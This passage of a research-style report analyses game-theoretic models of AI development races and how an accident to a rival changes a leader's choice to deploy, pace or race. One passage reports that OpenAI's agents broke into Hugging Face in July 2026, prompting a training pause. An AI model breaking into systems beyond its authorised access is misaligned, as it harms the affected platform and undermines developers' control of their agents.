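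A setback to the rival can make D affect the leader's decision again. In Tan's account, a leader that no longer fears being overtaken deploys only if V is above the break-even value, which includes D. Suppose V is 30. If an accident doubles D to 100 but B remains close behind, A deploys, because V only has to exceed 12.5. If the accident puts B out of contention for years but D stays at 50, A also deploys, because V only has to exceed 25. A waits only if the accident does both, because V would then have to reach 37.5.

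### When only the rival looks more dangerous

An accident that A blames on B's own methods has the opposite effect. Suppose A still gives its own system a 0.8 chance of being safe but now gives B's only 0.7. If B went first, the chance of disaster would be 10 percentage points higher than if A did, and with D at 50 this costs A an expected 5. A can avoid that cost by deploying before B. For S = 0, its threshold becomes

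V = (I − D(π_A − π_B))/π_A

which is 6.25, half of what it was. Tan calls the additional term, D(π_A − π_B), the "saviour premium". It makes D matter again, but in the wrong direction, because the worse a disaster would be, the sooner A deploys.

| What the accident changes | Value at which A deploys | Value at which A breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 25 |
| D rises from 50 to 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
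| π falls to 0.7 for both | 14.3 | 35.7 |
| π falls to 0.7 for B only | 6.25 | 25 |
| π falls to 0.7 for B only, and D rises to 100 | 0 | 37.5 |

Most accidents would probably fall between the shared and the rival-specific case. Suppose B's π falls by 0.1 and A applies a fraction ρ of that fall to itself. With ρ at 0.5, A's π is 0.75 and its threshold is 10, down from 12.5 before the accident. The threshold rises only if ρ is more than 0.8. In general, ρ has to exceed D/(D + I/π), where π is the value from before the accident, however far B's π falls. If D is 100, ρ has to exceed 0.89. The accident therefore slows a leader that regards disaster as extremely bad only if the leader is very sure that it shares B's problem.

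Developers may be inclined to underestimate ρ. According to Tan, the heads of three AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, have justified rapid development by a belief that their own approach to safety is better. If two developers each assign a π of 0.8 to themselves and 0.7 to the other, both thresholds fall to 6.25, although at least one developer is wrong.

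The saviour premium also depends on B still being able to deploy. If the accident has halted B for years, A has no deployment by B to prevent, so its low opinion of B gives it no reason to hurry. The premium is strongest after an accident that discredits B without slowing it.

### Enough shared danger can make restraint stable

In some other models, a large enough shared danger does deter states from racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two states that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and being first is better than being second by an amount g. If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first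 with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c.

A state that accelerates against a restrained rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)g and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

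Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 20. The table shows A's payoffs if an accident raises c from 10 to 30.

| A's choice | Rival restrained, c = 10 | Rival accelerates, c = 10 | Rival restrained, c = 30 | Rival accelerates, c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Before the accident, A prefers to accelerate whatever its rival does. Afterward, A prefers the baseline if the rival is restrained, but still gains 20 by accelerating if the rival accelerates. In that case, A bears the shared loss either way, so the loss cancels out when A compares its options, just as D does in Tan's model.

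One developer's fear isn't enough to slow the race. If the accident convinces A that c is 30 but the rival still thinks it is 10, the rival accelerates whatever A does, and A's best response is to accelerate as well. Abraham and colleagues assume that both states have the same information, and they stress that even states that agree on the danger will not cooperate unless each can verify what the other is doing.

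The accident might also reduce the benefits of acceleration. Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents during accelerated development could cause a public backlash that stalls progress and shrinks the first-mover advantage. In the example with c at 10, restraint becomes an equilibrium once g falls from 80 to below 40. A version of their model with repeated rounds adds the returns that states earn before AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI per round and c at 10, restraint is stable if a state earns at least 1.1 more per round by staying at the baseline than by accelerating alone. Lawsuits and lost customers after an accident could conceivably produce a difference of that size, even if nobody changed their view of the ultimate danger.

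Roussel and colleagues also find a coordination game, in a model where one state can be ahead of the other. If the winner again takes everything, technological uncertainty is 0.1, and neither state is ahead, both are sure to race as long as C, the cost of a disaster relative to a safe win, is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, there are two equilibria, one where both race and one where both pause. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

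If an accident raised both states' estimate of C from 1 to 4, a joint pause would become possible but not certain. If the accident also gave one state a lead of 0.2, a joint pause would become the only equilibrium, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then prefer to pause too. With a lead of 0.4, the laggard would have so little chance of winning while paused that it would race while the leader paused.

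States respond to the cost C as they perceive it, and Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements, opinion polls and government action since 2023 that this perceived cost has been rising. However, public concern is only weak evidence of what governments would do in a race. The model also gives both states the same C.

### Whether one developer's restraint lowers the common risk

The two sides differ mainly in what they assume happens when one developer holds back. In Tan's model, the other developer deploys instead, with the same probability of disaster, so the size of the disaster gives neither a reason to hold back. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one state's restraint removes the additional risk if the other state also holds back, and otherwise has no effect.

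In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the winner's safety, so a state with some chance of winning lowers the risk by pausing, even if the other keeps racing. When two states are level, a pause by one reduces the probability of disaster from 15% to about 12%. A pause by a leader with a lead of 0.2 reduces it to about 6%. Because a leader's pause reduces the risk more than a level competitor's, fear of disaster has more influence on what a leader does.

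Tan replies that the RAND report describes the decision before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that starting point. They accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. They also think racing adds other dangers, including preventive war and less effective safety research. On their account, restraint lowers the shared risk both directly and by making the rival less likely to race.

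*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions that usually support racing, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Under these assumptions, a race risks war between great powers as well as loss of control. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which states would cooperate if they could rely on each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. If dangers accumulate across every developer's systems, restraint by one developer lowers the total risk even if the others continue.

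Tan's assumption fits best when two developers are both about to deploy a decisive system and each will do so at once if the other hesitates. It fits less well when deployment is years away, or when the accident has halted B. In Tan's formula for safety, with a learning rate of 0.2, a ninth year of research raises π from 0.80 to 0.83. If B can't deploy during that year, A lowers the risk for both of them by waiting, so A has a reason to consider the size of D. If a third developer is ready to deploy in B's place with a system no safer than A's current one, A doesn't get the extra year before someone deploys, and the larger D has no effect on A's decision.

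## When a rival stops for good: why the leader may stop too

If an accident removes B from the race permanently and no third developer takes its place, nobody can overtake A. In "Racing to the precipice", A would then take every precaution, because going faster gains it nothing once it is sure of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's "Racing to Ruin", A has a reason to continue because each advance in capability also raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh still find that when one firm stops, this can lead the other to stop too, though often not immediately.

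In the model, two firms start with equal capability and each gain one unit of it per unit of time. Each firm decides only when to stop. Stopping is permanent, and the other firm sees it at once. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep their profits.

### How far a lone survivor goes

Suppose B has stopped and A is deciding whether to advance a little further. Advancing would raise A's profits by some proportion in every later year, but it would also carry a small risk of losing them all. The gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits, so the discount rate doesn't affect the decision. A continues as long as its proportional gain exceeds the hazard rate.

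How much A gains from an advance depends on how far behind B is. Suppose the two firms divide a fixed pool of profit in what economists call a logit contest, where A's share is e^a/(e^a + e^b) and a and b are the firms' capabilities. A's proportional gain from a small advance equals B's share of the pool, because that is what A still has to win. This proportional gain is 0.5 per unit of capability when the firms are level and 0.1 when A already has 90% of the pool.

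If the hazard rate is 0.3 per unit and the firms are level when B stops, A continues because B's share, 0.5, exceeds 0.3. That share shrinks as A advances, and A stops when it reaches 0.3. A's lead is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If A was already further ahead than that when B stopped, A stops immediately.

These numbers are a special case of the contest example in *Racing to Ruin*, though they do not appear in the paper. There, the pool also grows with the firm's own capability at a rate β, and γ measures how sharply the shares respond to a lead. The proportional gain is β plus γ times the rival's share. With β = 0, γ = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.3, the paper's formulas give the same gain of 0.5 at a tie and the same stopping point of 0.85 against a rival that never left the starting level.

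The table shows how A's stopping point changes with the hazard rate. Its last column assumes that A is right about the hazard.

| Hazard rate A believes in | Lead at which A stops | A's share of profit | Chance of disaster after B stops at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 80% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 70% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Both effects of B's accident encourage A to stop in this case. B's exit alone makes A stop at a lead of 0.85. If the accident also raises A's perceived hazard from 0.3 to 0.4, A stops at 0.41. If the true hazard is still 0.3, the added fear cuts the chance of disaster after B's exit from 22% to 11%. Even 11% is a large risk, which A accepts because it considers only its own profits.

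### The lower and upper bounds

Working out what B's exit changes requires knowing how far the race would have gone without it. Fudenberg and Koh put a lower and an upper bound on the final frontier. The lower bound is the level at which a monopolist, defined as a firm whose rival never left the starting level, would stop. The upper bound is the level at which a firm would stop if it were tied with its rival and always believed, wrongly, that the rival was about to stop.

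A firm has the most reason to continue when it believes its rival has stopped for good, since it expects to pull ahead. At the upper bound, even this prospect isn't worth the hazard, so if one firm stops there, the other prefers to stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither goes further. The bound can fail if the firms don't immediately see each other stop or don't trust each other to act rationally.

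The firms stop at the same moment only at the upper bound. If the frontier ends below it, they stop at different times, because once B stopped, A would do better by going a little further.

Both bounds assume log-supermodularity, which means that a more advanced rival raises, or at least doesn't lower, the proportional return to a firm's own progress. This holds in the logit contest because a stronger rival has a larger share to lose. Under this assumption, A stops sooner if B drops out earlier.

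Fudenberg and Koh plot their contest example with β = 0.3, γ = 1 and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40% per unit of capability. Their formulas give a lower bound of 1.9 and an upper bound of 3.5. In the equilibrium they compute for this case, both firms continue to the upper bound. The results below come from applying their stopping rule to cases where B exits earlier. The chance of disaster is for the whole race, starting from level zero.

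| Level at which B drops out | Level at which A stops | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 74% |
| B does not drop out early | 3.5 | 78% |

If an accident removes B at level 1, A therefore stops about a third short of where it would otherwise have gone. Removing B at level 3 makes little difference to where A stops.

In the simpler example with a constant hazard of 0.3, the race has no upper bound, because two level firms always have a proportional gain of 0.5. If the pool is worth 1 a year, each unit of capability takes a year and the discount rate is 10%, endless racing is worth 1.25 to each firm. Stopping first at a tie is worth 2.4, and stopping second is worth 5.4. Both firms therefore prefer that someone stops, but each would rather the other stopped first. An accident that forces B out makes B the first to stop. Not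 counting the damage from the accident, B ends up better off than in an endless race, but it gets less than half as much as A.

A rival's exit matters most when capability mainly takes profit away from competitors. In another example from *Racing to Ruin*, two firms sell the same product and capability lowers their production costs. With a constant hazard of 0.5, a large market and costs that fall quickly, the bounds are 0.51 and 0.59, so B's exit could change where A stops only slightly. If profits instead grow at a fixed proportional rate whatever the rival does, the bounds are equal and B's exit has no effect.

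The assumption can also fail. Suppose A earns 1 a year from existing contracts and 0.5 from a new product whose profits grow 50% with each unit of capability. Another unit would raise A's total profit by 0.25, or 17%. If B's exit doubles the new product's profits, another unit would raise A's total by 0.5 out of 2, or 25%. At a hazard of 0.2, A would stop if B stopped developing but stayed in the market, and would continue if B left. A rival's exit can therefore prolong development if it opens up business that only a more capable developer can win.

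### Effort and the gap in patent races

Patent-race theory also predicts that a leader reduces its effort when its rival falls behind, although the theory leaves out the danger of disaster. Harris and Vickers found in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. A setback that widens the gap should therefore reduce effort. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) credits them with introducing the tug-of-war model, in which two firms compete for a patent by pulling a marker towards opposite ends of a line.

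A best-of-three contest shows why effort falls. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for effort in each round. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a firm's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total effort. If each firm has won one round, the winner of the last round takes the whole prize. Each firm spends 0.25 on that round and expects a net gain of 0.25.

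If A leads one win to none, winning the next round gives A the prize instead of a tie worth 0.25, so the round is worth 0.75 to A. B can gain only a tie, so the round is worth 0.25 to B. A then spends 0.14 and B spends 0.05, and A wins the round 75% of the time. Both spend less than they would at a tie, B because it will probably lose and A because B spends little.

Economists call a laggard's tendency to reduce its effort the discouragement effect. Konrad's *Dynamic Contests* (2010) identifies it as a common pattern in races, tugs-of-war and other contests. Deng and colleagues find that in a long tug-of-war, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up almost completely, even when the leader is still far from winning.

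The experimental evidence is mixed. Zizzo (2001), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the 1987 model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the theory. Their players chose no, low or high effort in each round, and high effort cost more than three times as much as low effort. In equilibrium, tied players both choose high effort, but once the gap reaches two steps, the follower gives up and the leader drops to low effort. In the experiment, average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. However, effort in this game always produced progress, whereas progress in the model Zizzo tested was uncertain,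 as it is in AI development.

Even where the theory holds, the leader may slow down without stopping. In Kassab and Xie's equilibrium, it still reaches the finish line, only more slowly. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it were the only player, in which case a rival's exit would not change its behaviour. If disaster strikes when capability crosses an unknown threshold, as in *Racing to Ruin*, reaching the same level more slowly carries the same total risk unless safety improves in the meantime.

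### Conditions an AI accident may not meet

A serious accident may halt a developer for months rather than permanently. Suppose B halts at a tie, and A advances to a lead of 0.85 and stops. When B resumes, its share rises above 0.3, so A's proportional gain exceeds the hazard again and A wants to resume too. If A can, its pause may last no longer than B's. If A had to stop permanently, it might not stop at all, because B could return and overtake it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows reversible pauses, so it fits a temporary halt better than a model in which stopping is permanent.

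A third developer can also keep A going. With three equally advanced firms in a logit contest, A's proportional gain is the combined share of its rivals, or 0.67. If B drops out while A and C advance together, B's share shrinks towards zero, but C holds about half of the pool. A's gain then falls only to 0.5, which is still above a hazard of 0.3. If A will stop only after every other firm has, one accident is unlikely to stop it.

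B's exit can also make it safer for A to continue. In the main model, risk depends only on the frontier, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it might depend on every firm's capability, so that one firm's stop emboldens the others. If B's exit lowered the hazard from 0.3 to 0.2, A would stop at a lead of 1.39 instead of 0.85. Fear from the accident would make A stop earlier only if it more than offset this fall in the hazard.

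The result also fails if existing systems stay dangerous after A stops, because stopping then protects A only from increases in the hazard. In the example with a constant hazard, stopping gives no protection, so a lone survivor would never stop, however high the hazard was.

The result depends most on how much A would profit from greater capability if it had no competitors. The simple logit contest sets β, the rate at which the pool grows with A's own capability, to zero. If β is 0.2, A's proportional gain is 0.2 plus B's share, so A continues until that share falls to 0.1. A's lead is then 2.2, and the chance of disaster after B's exit is 48%, up from 22% when β is zero. If β is 0.3 or more, A never stops, because monopoly profits alone justify the hazard. A β of zero seems unlikely for AI, since more capable systems can do work that customers previously couldn't buy from anyone. A developer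 that expects its market to keep growing this way will stop only if it thinks the hazard is high or also counts the harm a disaster would do to others.

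## When a wider lead makes slowing less attractive

A rival that loses some capability or halts for a time can still catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) allows for this and examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In the paper's model, a leader that slows down has to let its rival catch up before the rival will slow down too. A setback to the rival makes that wait longer, so a leader that would have slowed down before the rival's accident may race afterwards.

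### Speeds, safety and profits

Firms A and B each choose a speed between 0 and 1, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1, so a firm at full speed advances faster than the threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard rate either stays constant or rises with the leading firm's distance from it.

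Until a disaster happens, A earns exp(αa − βb), where a and b are the capabilities of firms A and B. α is the rate at which A's progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which B's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing.

The examples below use α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate r of 3 and g = 0.5, values from one of the paper's illustrations. The paper doesn't say how long a unit of time is. If it is ten years, A discounts the future at 30% a year, its own racing raises its profits by 20% a year, and B's racing lowers them by 10% a year. A lead of 0.1 is then one year of development at full speed.

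Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of play. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, the firm that is behind still races, but the leader chooses between racing on and letting its rival catch up. A leader below the threshold races until it gets there. Once on the threshold, it lets its rival catch up by advancing at speed g, which keeps it on the threshold and out of danger. When the firms are level, both advance at speed g.

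While B is behind, it can race without adding to the danger. Racing raises B's profits and shortens the time A has to wait for B.

### Where the two cutoffs come from

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, and A is on the threshold with B behind. A's profits then grow at one of three rates. Subtracting the hazard from each rate shows which situation A prefers. The last two columns use λ = 0.9 and show what staying in each situation forever is worth to A, as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time.

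| Situation | Growth of A's profits, less hazard | With λ = 0.9 | Value if it lasted forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | α − β − λ | 0.1 | 0.345 |
| A paces while B catches up | gα − β | 0 | 0.333 |
| Both pace | g(α − β) | 0.5 | 0.400 |

Joint pacing is the best of the three for A, and having B catch up is the worst. While B is catching up, A's profits stay flat because B's progress cancels the gains from A's own progress.

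The paper's two cutoffs for the hazard λ follow from these growth rates. Joint pacing cannot last if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, because either firm would gain by racing. Racing beats letting the rival catch up if λ is below (1 − g)α, which is 1. Between 0.5 and 1, the racing profile and the pacing profile are both equilibria. Above 1, only the pacing profile is an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival were certain to race forever.

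If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable, and compare it with the same two cutoffs. Faster safety progress and a higher hazard each make pacing easier to sustain.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms can also respond to past behaviour, low risk forces them to race only when they discount the future heavily enough. In the example, r + λ would have to exceed 5, but it is below 4.

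### How a setback postpones the reward for pacing

A's lead, G, matters in the middle range of hazards, where A wants joint pacing but has to get through the catch-up period first. B closes the gap at speed 1 − g, so catching up takes G/(1 − g). An appendix to the paper gives the value to A of pacing from the threshold:

1/k + exp(−kG/(1 − g)) × (P − 1/k)

Here k = r + β − gα and P = 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing would be worth 1/k if B never caught up, which is 0.333 in the example. Joint pacing is worth P, which is 0.400. As the lead grows, the exponential moves A's payoff from P towards 1/k. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ) whatever the lead, because two racing firms stay the same distance apart.

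The next table shows the results of these formulas for four leads, with λ = 0.9. The numbers are calculated from the paper's payoffs and do not appear in the paper.

| A's lead | Time until B catches up | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Lowest hazard at which A paces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 | 0.703 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.830 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.904 |
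| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.339 | 0.345 | 0.947 |

With a lead of 0.1, A slows down. If an accident reduces B's capability by 0.3, A's lead grows to 0.4 and A races, because B would now take four times as long to catch up and A's profits would not grow during that time. If a unit is ten years, the wait grows from two years to eight.

The largest lead at which A still paces is about 0.10 if λ is 0.7, 0.29 if it is 0.9, and 0.41 if it is 0.95. If λ is 1 or more, A paces at any lead, because even an endless catch-up period is at least as good as racing.

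Fudenberg and Koh prove that, within the pacing profile, widening the gap can turn a leader that would have waited into one that races, but never the reverse. They also show that a leader that starts waiting has no reason to stop, because pacing becomes more attractive as the gap closes.

A more patient leader will accept a longer wait. With λ at 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the largest lead at which A paces from 0.29 to 0.46, and doubling the rate to 6 lowers it to 0.14. (When the hazard is constant, the two cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate, so patience matters here only through the wait.)

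In this example, with a lead of 0.4, racing is worth only 1.6% more to A than pacing. But it carries a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time, compared with none under pacing. B would gain about thirteen times as much from A's pacing as A would lose, so both firms could benefit from a deal if they were able to make one.

In "Racing to the precipice", a longer lead results in more safety, but this finding depends on the leader caring only about winning safely. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader, A, earns money for as long as its lead lasts, and it can get its rival to slow down only by giving up that lead.

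### The paper's own illustrations

One of the paper's figures starts from the same position as the first row of the table, with A on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. Its hazard rises with distance above the threshold, at a rate chosen to make the effective hazard 0.9. The values match those for a constant hazard because A is never above the threshold while it paces, and the chosen rate makes racing from the threshold worth the same.

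The figure shows two futures after A slows down. If B also slows down once it catches up, the result is permanent safety. If B keeps racing, A has given up its lead for a brief safe period and has to start racing again. Fudenberg and Koh value this second outcome at 0.3396, below the 0.3448 from racing at once. The 0.370 in the table therefore applies only if B also slows down.

A second figure maps the leader's best choice for every combination of lead and distance above the threshold. In that example, safety advances at 0.9 and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff, so a leader on the threshold paces regardless of its lead. Above the threshold, the lead still matters, because a wider lead can only shrink the region in which the leader pauses. In some positions, the leader does best to race a little further before pausing. This can happen when the hazard starts near zero and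 builds up gradually, but not when it is constant.

### How much fear offsets a given setback

For the example values, the lowest perceived hazard at which A paces is 15/(5 + exp(−6G)) − 2, shown in the last column of the table above. An accident that sets B back must leave the perceived hazard at or above this level for A to keep pacing.

Suppose A leads by 0.15 and believes the hazard is 0.80, so it paces. B then has an accident that doubles A's lead to 0.30.

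| Hazard A believes in | A's lead | Value of pacing | Value of racing | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (before the accident) | 0.15 | 0.360 | 0.357 | Pace |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.344 | 0.357 | Race |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.344 | 0.351 | Race |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.344 | 0.339 | Pace |

Even if the accident raises A's perceived hazard to 0.85, A goes faster than before. A goes back to pacing only once the perceived hazard reaches 0.904, which is 13% above its level before the accident.

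An accident could easily have an effect that large. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, one accident raised A's expected accident rate by 51% if A was sure that it shared B's risk. If the hazard rises in proportion to the accident rate, A needs to see only about a one-in-four chance that it shares B's risk for its perceived hazard to rise by 13%. If A blames the accident almost entirely on B's own methods, B's setback affects A's choice more than A's fear of an accident of its own, and A races.

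Each additional loss to B matters less than the one before. Raising A's lead from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the hazard needed for pacing by 0.127, while raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 increases that hazard by only 0.043. By then B would catch up so far in the future that a further delay hardly changes the present value of catching up.

There is also a limit to how much A's perceived hazard must rise to keep it pacing after a setback to B. A leader on the threshold never paces at a hazard below (1 − g)(α − β), and it paces at any lead once the hazard reaches (1 − g)α. If A was pacing before the accident, multiplying its perceived hazard by α/(α − β) is therefore always enough. That factor is 2 in the example, so if the accident doubles A's perceived hazard, A keeps pacing however large B's setback is. The factor would be 4 if β were 1.5. A setback is more likely to outweigh the increase in fear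 in a market where a rival's progress takes away most of what a firm gains from its own.

The rival's setback can also keep a racing leader from slowing down. If A leads by 0.15 and perceives a hazard of 0.70, it races. An accident that raised the perceived hazard to 0.80 without changing the lead would make A pace, but if the accident also doubles the lead, A keeps racing. An observer who sees no change in A's speed might wrongly conclude that the accident didn't worry A. If the perceived hazard stays below 0.5 even after the accident, A races before and after it, whatever the size of its lead.

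If the accident happens to A, these effects reverse. Suppose A is at the threshold with a lead of 0.4 and a perceived hazard of 0.9, so it is about to race. An accident then reduces its capability by 0.2. A is now below the threshold and can race back up to it without danger, while B also races and stays 0.2 behind. When A reaches the threshold again, its lead is small enough that it paces.

### When capability is already ahead of safety

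So far A has been exactly on the threshold, where slowing down removes all the danger at once. If A is already above the threshold, it remains in danger while it waits for safety to catch up.

Suppose A leads by 0.1, is 0.05 above the threshold and faces a constant hazard of 0.9. If A pauses, B and the safety threshold both reach A's level after 0.1 units of time, and the two firms can then pace together. Even with this convenient timing, pausing is worth 0.324 to A, compared with 0.345 for racing. A would have paced if it had been on the threshold with the same lead and hazard. Here, A would pause only if it perceived a hazard of at least about 1.16.

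A's response therefore depends on how it interprets B's accident. If A concludes that being above the threshold is more dangerous than it had thought, it becomes more willing to wait in this example. But if A concludes that safety research is further behind than it had thought, it will expect a longer wait and may start to race. A could plausibly draw both conclusions from the same accident.

If safety is too far behind, firms that count only their own profits will race whatever they believe about the danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9, even two level firms will wait only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. A higher hazard extends that range at first, but it also makes waiting more dangerous. With these values, the range never exceeds about 0.17, however high the hazard. At that distance, safety needs 0.34 units of time to catch up, or a little over three years if a unit is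 ten years.

### A rival that doesn't race

A's incentive to pace depends on B racing to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played in pairs and tended to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This fits the assumption that B will race, because an Unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps and a Safe choice moved them one.

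The same experiment offers less support for the idea that a larger lead encourages racing. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more careful when they were ahead. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not detectably change behaviour, which suggests that players responded more to each other than to the danger. However, the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, and the race soon ended, so leaders did not face the choice in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where slowing down means giving up a profitable lead for shared safety.

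A real rival might halt after an accident instead of racing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the breach had forced the company to pause its training. A halt delays catch-up just as lost capability does. Under the same formulas, with λ at 0.9 and a lead of 0.1, A keeps pacing if B halts for less than about 0.2 units of time and races if the halt is longer. The largest loss of capability that leaves A pacing is almost the same, at 0.19.

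A rival might also slow down because the leader has. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should respond to one firm's credible commitment to caution by slowing down themselves. If B were willing to slow down while behind, A could have a safe race without losing its lead, and a setback to B would no longer postpone the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, B has no reason to do this, because slowing down while behind makes nobody safer and makes A less willing to wait. B's restraint would reduce the danger directly only if B's own systems were dangerous too.

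Lost capability may also be easier to rebuild than it was to build the first time. If B still has its data and researchers, it could recover faster than the model's speed limit allows, and the effect on A's choice would be smaller.

### Profits that grow at the same rate at any lead

In this model, another unit of capability raises A's profits by the same proportion however far ahead A is. In the main example of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a leader gains proportionally less from each advance as it takes over the market, so a rival's permanent exit makes the leader stop sooner. With the profits in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, B's permanent exit does not encourage A to slow down. A paces only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, the same cutoff as for a leader whose rival will never catch up.

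The patent-race theory of Harris and Vickers also suggests that the leader would slow down. A setback to B could therefore slow A down because A has less left to win, or speed it up because joint pacing is now further away. A seems more likely to speed up if better AI keeps opening new markets, and to slow down if developers mostly compete for the same customers.

If the customers who leave B for A after the accident raise A's profits by the same proportion whether it races or paces, both options become more valuable but A's choice doesn't change. If those customers would return to B once it caught up, A would have one more reason to stay ahead.

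### Safety that advances by itself

The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed makes waiting useful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* partly supports this assumption, arguing that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work, so slowing capabilities leaves more time for safety at each stage. But if AI systems do most of the safety research, its speed probably depends on how capable they are. A leader that slowed down might then also slow safety research and gain less from waiting.

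Small changes in g have large effects on A's choice. With λ at 0.9, the largest lead at which A paces is 0.15 if g is 0.4 and 0.29 if g is 0.5. If g is 0.55 or more, A paces at any lead. A raced after the setback raised its lead from 0.1 to 0.4, but it would have kept pacing if the accident had also led to enough new safety work to raise g from 0.50 to 0.53, an increase of 6%. An increase of about 5% in perceived hazard would also have been enough. If B had been doing much of the industry's safety research and the accident stopped that work, g would fall, giving A a further reason to race.

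### Both firms may race anyway

Between the two cutoffs, the racing profile is also an equilibrium. The earlier claims about A's willingness to pace in that range assume that both firms expect the pacing profile. If A expects B to keep racing after B catches up, A races at any lead, and a setback to B does not change A's choice.

Some developers appear to reason this way. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. When it did, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

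A may slow down even if it isn't certain that B will reciprocate. Suppose A thinks B might pace after catching up, and plans to race again if B doesn't. With a hazard of 0.9 and a lead of 0.1, A slows down if it thinks the probability that B will pace is at least 17%. With a lead of 0.2, the probability has to be at least 48%, and with a lead above 0.29, A won't slow down even if it is certain B will pace. If A thinks the hazard is 0.95 instead, the required probability at a lead of 0.2 falls to 21%. An accident therefore raises the required probability if it only sets B back, and lowers it if it only frightens A.

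The firms could also support pacing by threatening to race forever if one of them breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works between level firms when the hazard is in the middle range, although it becomes harder if firms can hide their internal progress for longer. The threat is less effective when one firm has a long lead, because the leader would have to slow down well before its rival was close enough to slow down in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, find a similar obstacle in a model where a leader shares discoveries with a laggard that gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

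## How the developer that had the accident and the remaining competitors respond

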